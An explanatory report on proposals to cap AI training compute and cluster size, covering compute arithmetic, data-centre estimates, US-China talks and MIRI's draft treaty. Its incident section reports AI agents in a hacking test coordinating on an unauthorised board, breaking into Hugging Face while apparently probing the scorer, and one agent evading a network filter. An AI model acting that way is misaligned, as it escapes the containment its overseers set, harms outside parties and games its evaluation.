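# International restrictions on large AI training clusters, and threats of force against them

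## Training clusters and the case for restricting them

Developers create the most capable AI models in training clusters, which are large sets of specialised chips networked to train one model together. Some researchers and officials want governments to restrict these clusters by international agreement, because they fear what a far more capable AI, or a state that controlled one, might do. Their proposals include caps on the size of training runs, inspections, controls on chip production and bans on some research. A few would allow force, or the threat of it, against a cluster that violates the rules. The United States and China are central to these plans because their companies do most of the work on the most advanced AI. No such agreement exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,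 but they concede that the political will for it is missing.

### From chips to a trained model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its behaviour. Training sets those numbers. The cluster runs the model over a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, works backwards to find how each parameter should change, and repeats this a huge number of times. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, needs only the first of these steps.

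Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. "Compute" can mean this amount of calculation or the hardware that performs it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, a forward pass takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). The backward pass takes about four more, so training takes about six, while inference, which uses only the forward pass, takes about two. The same chips can do both, which complicates any plan to stop one and allow the other.

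An outsider who knows nothing about the model can still estimate the total from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × time

Analysts usually measure the second term, performance per chip, against Nvidia's H100, which has a theoretical peak of close to 10¹⁵ operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. They convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare sites with different hardware. The third term, the fraction of peak performance achieved in practice, is well below one because chips sit idle while data moves through memory and earlier calculations finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models. Slow network links also leave chips idle, since thousands of chips working on one model must keep exchanging partial results. Most frontier runs last two to four months.

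Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s. Counting from parameters and tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and needed about 67 days. Erben and colleagues report that this way of counting and the one based on chips and training time typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. That is accurate enough to distinguish a frontier run from a small one, but people could still dispute whether a run close to a legal limit had exceeded it.

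The electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. The largest sites now need as much power as a city, and a developer cannot use its chips without a grid connection or generators.

### The largest clusters in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, estimated the following sizes in November 2026. "IT power" is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone; cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. The users column comes from data Epoch AI published in June and from its page for Colossus 2.

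| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

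All five are in the United States. If every chip in Colossus 2 trained one model for 90 days at 40% of peak, the formula gives about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 120 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is an upper limit, because three companies share the site and a data centre can run many jobs at once.

The figures are also approximate and go out of date quickly. The method behind Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) comes within a factor of 1.4 of the true power figure about 80% of the time. The ranking, dated November 6, still had New Carlisle in first place, and it projects 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so each megawatt now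 supports more computing.

China's known sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's own chips and 170 MW of IT power. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's June data. Customs and production records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

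Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent it from companies such as these, so a rule on clusters would bind the companies that own them as well as the developers that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error.

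Only part of that capacity is used to train models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and the rest for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on the largest runs would therefore not affect much of a developer's research unless it were low enough to cover experiments too.

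### Why clusters attract regulators

Few other inputs to AI are as easy to count as computing hardware. Algorithms fit on a memory stick and researchers carry ideas in their heads, but a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive machines running for months. Erben and colleagues add that training compute broadly tracks what a model can do and that a developer can estimate it before the run begins. Outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Training compute also tracks spending, so a rule based on it applies to the richest developers and spares the small ones.

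Large training clusters are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs the growth of the Memphis site largely from overhead images. In September 2025 analysts counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of hardware, and saw gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. A later company filing described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors and 210 MW, close to the estimate. By June 2026 the site had cost an estimated $35.8 billion. Such sites are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East.

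Governments can also restrict the supply of AI chips, because few companies make them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon supply most of the hardware in the sites Epoch tracks, and advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The supply of chips will probably stay narrow for at least a few years. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, should ease as Chinese production grows, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing per unit of memory should grow from almost three-fold to nine-fold over the same period, which would offset much of Huawei's gain. Smuggling is the larger problem for now. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China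 by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate's wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, reflects how hard it is to track chips after they leave the factory.

Visibility is more fragile because it depends on size. At 40% of peak throughput, a training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 12,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. That much computing power would draw around 10 MW at the energy efficiency of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's tracker generally covers sites of roughly 100 MW or more, and in September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors can therefore find the largest clusters fairly easily, but a run that was at the frontier in 2024 now fits in a building that would go unnoticed in satellite images. Better algorithms make detection harder still, because each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability.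 The stock of chips to monitor is also growing. Epoch finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

The link between training compute and capability has also weakened. Developers now use inference to improve results, by letting a model reason for longer when it answers and by having models generate training data for other models. Erben and colleagues still regard training compute as the best measure available before a model's release, but they would use it to pick out the 10 or 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to certify that everything below a threshold is safe. An agreement to stop dangerous AI would have to rely on the measure for more than choosing which models to scrutinize.

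### The dangers, and the case against restriction

Advocates of a halt, meaning an agreed stop to the training of more capable general models, worry most about losing control of superintelligence, which is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line; it emerges from training, and nobody can read a model's goals off its parameters or set them by hand. They say that present models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. They argue that a far more capable system with the same faults could disempower humanity, on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and that people would get no second attempt. They add that automation could shorten the time available, if AI systems took over AI research and improved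 their successors within months.

The faults in present models are well documented, but the claim that such faults could lead to human extinction rests on argument. Scher and colleagues say they do not defend that argument in full, and rely instead on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates reflect how worried the experts are and cannot be tested against past cases. A government could still think the risk worth reducing without accepting the higher estimates.

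A more familiar worry is that people could misuse capable models to mount large cyberattacks or design new biological weapons. AI could also give one state decisive power. AI that undermined a rival's nuclear deterrent would give both sides a reason to strike first, and AI used for surveillance and policing could entrench a regime at home. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive these dangers, unlike the loss of control, but a halt would reduce them too. Governments could therefore support a halt without expecting AI to take over.

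The main argument against restrictions also rests on fear of a rival's power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that authoritarian states would gain tools for repression at home and military dominance abroad if they led in AI. It adds that such states are more likely to hide failures, so their lead would raise the risk of catastrophic accidents. The paper proposes a coalition of democracies that would keep most of the world's AI infrastructure on its own territory. It does not call for a faster buildout overall, only for a shift in who is ahead, but a treaty that froze the leaders in place while others caught up would defeat that purpose.

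The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether rivals stop too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why advocates insist on a global agreement with inspections. Even if both countries fully complied, the United States would give up more under an equal cap, because it has about seven times China's share of the world's recent AI compute. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan.

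The other drawbacks of a halt are as much economic and medical as strategic, since it would give up whatever good the next models would have done. The largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A halt on training would not make all of that worthless, because existing models could stay in service, and serving them already takes a large share of the hardware. But investors are also paying for better models, and the companies that stand to lose are among the most powerful opponents a treaty could have.

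### Three uses of coercion

An agreement that must bind everyone raises the question of whether to use force, and people debating this often conflate three uses of it. States may coerce a violator or an outsider to enforce an agreement, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. Where no agreement exists, a state may threaten a rival's AI projects so that the rival expects any bid for dominance to fail, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Finally, the leading state may strike a competitor simply to keep its lead. The same attack could serve any of these purposes, but an argument that justifies force to enforce an agreement does not justify force to preserve a lead.

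Strategists and lawyers also distinguish preemptive attacks from preventive ones. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an imminent attack, while a preventive attack targets a danger that may arise later and is launched while the attacker still has the advantage. A strike on a training cluster would nearly always be preventive, because a training run is not an armed attack and nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. But a government convinced that a rival was weeks away from superintelligence might still call its strike preemptive.

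## How a serious AI incident could lead to an agreement

Governments have shown little will to restrict training clusters, and some analysts think that only a disaster will change this. A serious AI incident is an event that governments recognise as one in which AI caused, or nearly caused, grave harm. For an incident to lead to an agreement, it would have to alarm national leaders. Investigators would have to trace it to an AI system and rule out a human attacker or an ordinary fault. Leaders in Washington and Beijing would each have to conclude that the other country's systems could do the same, because otherwise they could treat the event as one company's failure. Officials would also need a proposal ready before the alarm faded. Several events in 2026 met some of these conditions.

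### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

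The break-in killed nobody, and OpenAI found the cause quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and by July 20 OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The cause came out quickly because OpenAI had records of its agents' activity and published what it found. Governments could not count on a secretive developer in a rival country to do the same.

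OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It did so because an agent had evaded a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pauses show that developers can stop training within days when they want to. But each company chose the terms of its pause and when to resume, and no competitor had to follow.

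By September the debate had moved from one company's safeguards to the pace of the whole industry. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. "Pacing", a term also used in the title of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", means slowing the training of more capable models without stopping it. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, China's leader, that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. On the same day Trump played down the danger and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei told CBS News that the hardest problem for American companies was what to do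 if China would not honour a slowdown.

The break-in supports restricting clusters only indirectly. It happened while OpenAI was testing agents, and the direct remedy is to isolate such tests better. A cap on training would help only by delaying the development of agents that are harder to contain.

### The outages of November 2026

In about a week starting November 12, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency's classified network. Conspiracy theories about a cyberattack spread online, and some people in the United States and Britain stocked up on generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). Other people blamed AI agents for the failures.

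The two best-documented failures had separate, ordinary causes. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings. At Microsoft, a software defect had gone unnoticed in the gateway servers since July. About 14% of capacity was already offline when a routine switchover sent extra traffic through the servers, and more than 80% of them stopped responding. In the air traffic failure, old telecommunications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites involved. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights on November 13 alone. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration said investigators had found no evidence of anything related to AI.

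AI may still have played an indirect part. Models now find software flaws very quickly, so companies hurry to patch them, and hurried patches can cause outages. Walker (2026) reports this explanation in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, but also reports that Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, doubts it and sees only the kind of cascading failure that networks have had for decades. Walker's figures also make the cluster of failures look less unusual. Users filed more problem reports that week than in any other week of the past year, but there had been three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with the usual five.

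On this evidence the outages were not AI incidents, although investigators had not yet found the root cause of the air traffic failure. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reported that Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but would not rule it out. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the Homeland Security Secretary claimed "98% certainty" that one of the failures was not a cyberattack, but that he also suggested AI systems that write code might be contributing.

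In the first week of a real AI incident, a technical fault could seem a plausible explanation, officials could be eager to reassure people, and the public could already have picked a culprit. If the system belonged to a rival state, that state's government would have good reason to encourage doubt. Washington and Beijing could then argue about the cause when they needed to discuss the remedy.

### What the United States and China have agreed

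Xi and the Biden administration had already discussed an emergency channel for AI at a meeting in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. People who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a more even-handed explanation: the Americans had sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China had sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Even so, in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

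Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks in spring 2026. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because it could break into computer systems, and alarm about it in Washington and Beijing prompted discreet discussions before Trump visited Beijing in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* also credits the model with putting AI safety back on the public agenda of the two countries. The break-in at Hugging Face came later, in July, so it may have added urgency to the diplomacy but cannot have started it.

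On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan but kept chip export controls out of the offer (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Washington then announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so an American statement about SI may not refer to systems far beyond human ability. Prescott (2026) writes in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit may have been a "fatal blunder" because it led to so little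 action.

By the end of November, the US and China had an understanding on alerts, plans to exchange advice on testing, and an oral agreement on military AI. In a speech that month, Bessent said the two governments were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026) and Mint (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*) both reported these aims. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security. The two governments could easily disagree about whether a break-in at a private company met that standard.

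Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI on November 19 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second wording is narrower and would leave lesser actions open to machines. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

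Neither government has accepted a slowdown, and nothing they have agreed would limit training clusters or provide for their inspection. Trump repeatedly rejected a slowdown in September, and China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering" when Americans debated one. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety rules, but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

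Officials on both sides now acknowledge the danger more openly. In September China's spy chief wrote that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking in Xi's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). But a leader who accepts that a rival's AI is dangerous may respond by racing harder. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

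### The "AI Chernobyl" forecast

Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect a deadlier event to change these calculations. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which published an assessment of catastrophic AI risk, commissioned by the US government, in 2024. In an interview with Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, they forecast an "AI Chernobyl" that would frighten Trump and Xi into negotiating a slowdown. In Jeremie Harris's example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. He expects Trump to then deal directly with Xi and insist that China stop as well. He says the United States does not yet have the technology to verify that China had stopped.

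In an earlier interview with Faggella, *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, the brothers called trusting Beijing dangerous and described continuing espionage in Western laboratories. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* takes Jeremie Harris's change of emphasis as a sign that other China hawks will come to favour agreements once they understand the technology. One man's change is weak evidence for that prediction, but it does suggest that support for a deal need not depend on goodwill towards China.

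The death toll in the example is extreme, at two million among 93 million people, or about 2%. When Hurricane Maria cut power across Puerto Rico in 2017, in many places for months, researchers at George Washington University estimated about 3,000 excess deaths in a population of 3.3 million, or roughly 0.1%. A blackout across much of the United States could be far worse because less help would come from outside. Still, the forecast does not depend on the two million figure, because thousands of deaths might frighten leaders enough to make an agreement if they were sure of the cause and feared a repeat.

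### A treaty or a deal between leaders

The Harris brothers interviewed arms control negotiators and became convinced that there will be no AI treaty between the United States and China if politics continues as it is. Jeremie Harris's main reason is that a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. He thinks a deal between the two leaders is more likely because Trump could make it himself.

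Recent history supports his doubts about treaties. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that three nuclear powers with unresolved disputes are unlikely to succeed in rebuilding the treaty-based system. It adds that cooperation on AI has made modest progress outside traditional arms control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also predicts a layered arrangement, built over at least one to two years, rather than a single treaty.

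But the negotiators' pessimism applies to normal politics, and a disaster that brought Trump and Xi together might also persuade the Senate to approve an agreement. In 1963 the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, seven weeks after it was signed.

The next president could abandon a leaders' deal, as Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was not a treaty. A promise to Xi would also give Trump no new authority under American law to stop a private company's training run. A 1961 statute requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States accepts militarily significant limits on its armaments, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a commercial training cluster counts as an armament. A leaders' deal would therefore suit a stop of a few months better than a halt meant to last for years. The draft by Scher and colleagues needs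 a stronger legal basis because it includes standing inspections and enforcement.

### Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On September 26 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it came into force a month later. Diplomats could work this fast partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. The convention also imposed only a light duty, to notify other states when an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border.

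The early-notification convention that states adopted after Chernobyl did not require them to close any reactors. They adopted a separate convention on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. If an "AI Chernobyl" followed this pattern, it would lead to an alert system, which the United States and China have begun to set up without a disaster, but not to restrictions on training more capable models.

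The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. They agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline and, together with Britain, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. They had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958 but had stalled over inspections on each other's soil. The treaty avoided this problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Both countries kept testing underground, which the treaty allowed, and kept building weapons. A comparable agreement on AI might cover the largest clusters, which satellites can see, and omit smaller ones that only inspectors could find.

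Chinese officials may not find the precedent of the Cuban missile crisis persuasive. In The Wire China, the writer Sebastian Mallaby recounts former Biden officials telling him that China has no "muscle memory" of the crisis, whereas American and Soviet leaders had lived through it. Mallaby was surprised, however, that people he met in China raised AI safety without prompting. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers spent more than a decade after the crisis building towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

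In both precedents, a shock led to an agreement, but a fair test has to include failures too. Covid-19 killed millions of people and worsened relations between Washington and Beijing, which still dispute its origin. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out. An AI disaster with a contested cause might resemble the pandemic more than Chernobyl, where it was soon clear which reactor had exploded.

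### Why an incident might not help

If governments wait for a disaster before they agree to restrictions, they may act too late. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely point of no return is when AI systems begin to improve themselves. If he is right, an incident could lead to a timely agreement only if it was harmful enough to frighten two governments but was caused by a system that people could still shut down. Nobody can show that such an incident would happen before AI systems reach that point. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who studies the Chinese military, told VOA that he expects deadly AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces a rethink. If so, governments may grow used to the lesser disasters.

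An incident could also speed up the race. The abilities that made Mythos alarming also made it look like a powerful cyberweapon, and a government that fears such a weapon may want its own. If the accident happened in the United States, American companies would face the strongest pressure to slow down. Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, told WVIA that Beijing might treat American worries about safety as an opportunity to push its own models around the world (*How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials, in turn, naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

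Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat, because American courts would enforce the rules at home while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese developers ignored them. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty. Effective inspections would answer much of this objection. But a deal that Trump and Xi made in the weeks after a disaster, before inspectors could check compliance, would be vulnerable to this kind of cheating.

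Haste could produce bad rules as well as unverifiable ones. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports continued talks but opposes binding commitments, and warns that finance ministries might negotiate formal frameworks mainly to show results from a summit. The temptation to do so would be greater after a disaster. Leaders might ban whatever had just gone wrong, such as agents with access to power grids, without restricting the training of the next model. They might also set a compute limit so low that it stopped harmless research, or so high that developers soon got around it with better algorithms.

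Some people have prepared proposals in advance. The Center for American Progress urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss the loss of human control at their September dialogue, although it expected no treaty. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with an OpenAI model, suggests quarterly meetings in a neutral country and a system for reporting incidents. These proposals are much more modest than the draft by Scher and colleagues, and closer to what the governments have accepted.

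Officials would still need institutions to carry out an agreement. An executive order in June 2026 began an American process for evaluating advanced models. According to the Asia Society, that process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it. China also divides the work among many agencies and has no evaluator with clear authority. If a disaster happened soon, leaders would have to decide which models to stop before either country had settled who should evaluate those models.

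## Limits on training runs and cluster size

Scher and colleagues have designed institutions that could make such decisions, and numerical limits for them to apply. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They released their draft in November 2025 and a further version in July 2026. The draft caps the computation used in a training run. It also caps the number of chips that anyone may keep together outside monitored sites, so that training a forbidden model in secret would take years.

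### Who would set the limits

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus. The Council would oversee a Coalition Technical Body, appointing its head and setting its budget. The Technical Body would track chips, test models and propose changes to the limits, but either government could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments. The Council would not have to adopt them, but any it did adopt would bind everyone.

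Scher and colleagues argue that this concentration of power is justified because the two countries lead in AI and a small group can act quickly. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the Technical Body could change a limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The paper also presents the consensus rule as a safeguard because it stops either government from loosening the limits alone, but the rule equally stops either from tightening them alone. Tightening will probably be needed more often, since the Technical Body would have to keep lowering the limits as algorithms improve just to hold capability steady. A government that preferred looser limits could let each emergency change expire.

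### The limits compared with known models

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, data and expected compute in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, although the Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

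Models that existed when the agreement took effect could stay in service, whatever their size. Developers could adapt them using at most 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which is training done after a model's main training run. Many of these models are already on computers around the world, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable.

The table sets these limits beside estimates for some well-known models and the thresholds in two existing laws.

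| Compute (FLOP) | Limit, law or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins under the draft |
| 10²³ | Draft's cap on post-training |
| 10²⁴ | Draft's cap on any training run |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) |
| 10²⁶ | California's law on frontier models applies |
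| 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest known runs in 2025 |

The cap is well below the compute used to train frontier models. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the permitted compute, and the largest runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by then, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The European and Californian laws have higher thresholds and impose only duties on developers who cross them.

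A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The ban would therefore affect start-ups and some university groups as well as the largest companies. This weakens a common argument for compute thresholds, that they burden only the richest developers.

MIRI chose such a low cap because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Researchers can use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but they have no reliable way to tell from that score which dangerous abilities the model will have. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late. It therefore recommends staying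 below the frontier, even though it does not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in this way.

MIRI calls the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that this much compute is too little to build superintelligence with the methods available before the agreement. The agreement would also be a gamble that later secret research would not make 10²² FLOP enough. If superintelligence required only 10²⁰ FLOP, a single H100 running at half its peak speed could supply that in a little over two days, so no limit on cluster size would help.

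States have agreed to numerical caps before. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Compliance was hard to verify. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, seismologists disagreed about how to convert tremors into explosive yield, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure. A cap on training compute could cause similar disputes. Estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, so a suspicious rival might conclude that a run declared at 7 × 10²³ FLOP was over the limit.

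### What 16 chips can do

The cap on clusters gives the cap on training runs practical force. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At 50% use they perform 8 × 10¹⁵, so the times to reach the two main thresholds are:

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about 15 days

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues give shorter times of 7.3 days and two years. They assume the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their definition counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer using this format would reach the legal limit in about half the time. They call 50% utilization realistic but optimistic, so most developers would take longer.

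The next table applies the 16-bit calculation to clusters of other sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 days | 6.3 years | 63 years |
| 16 | 15 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
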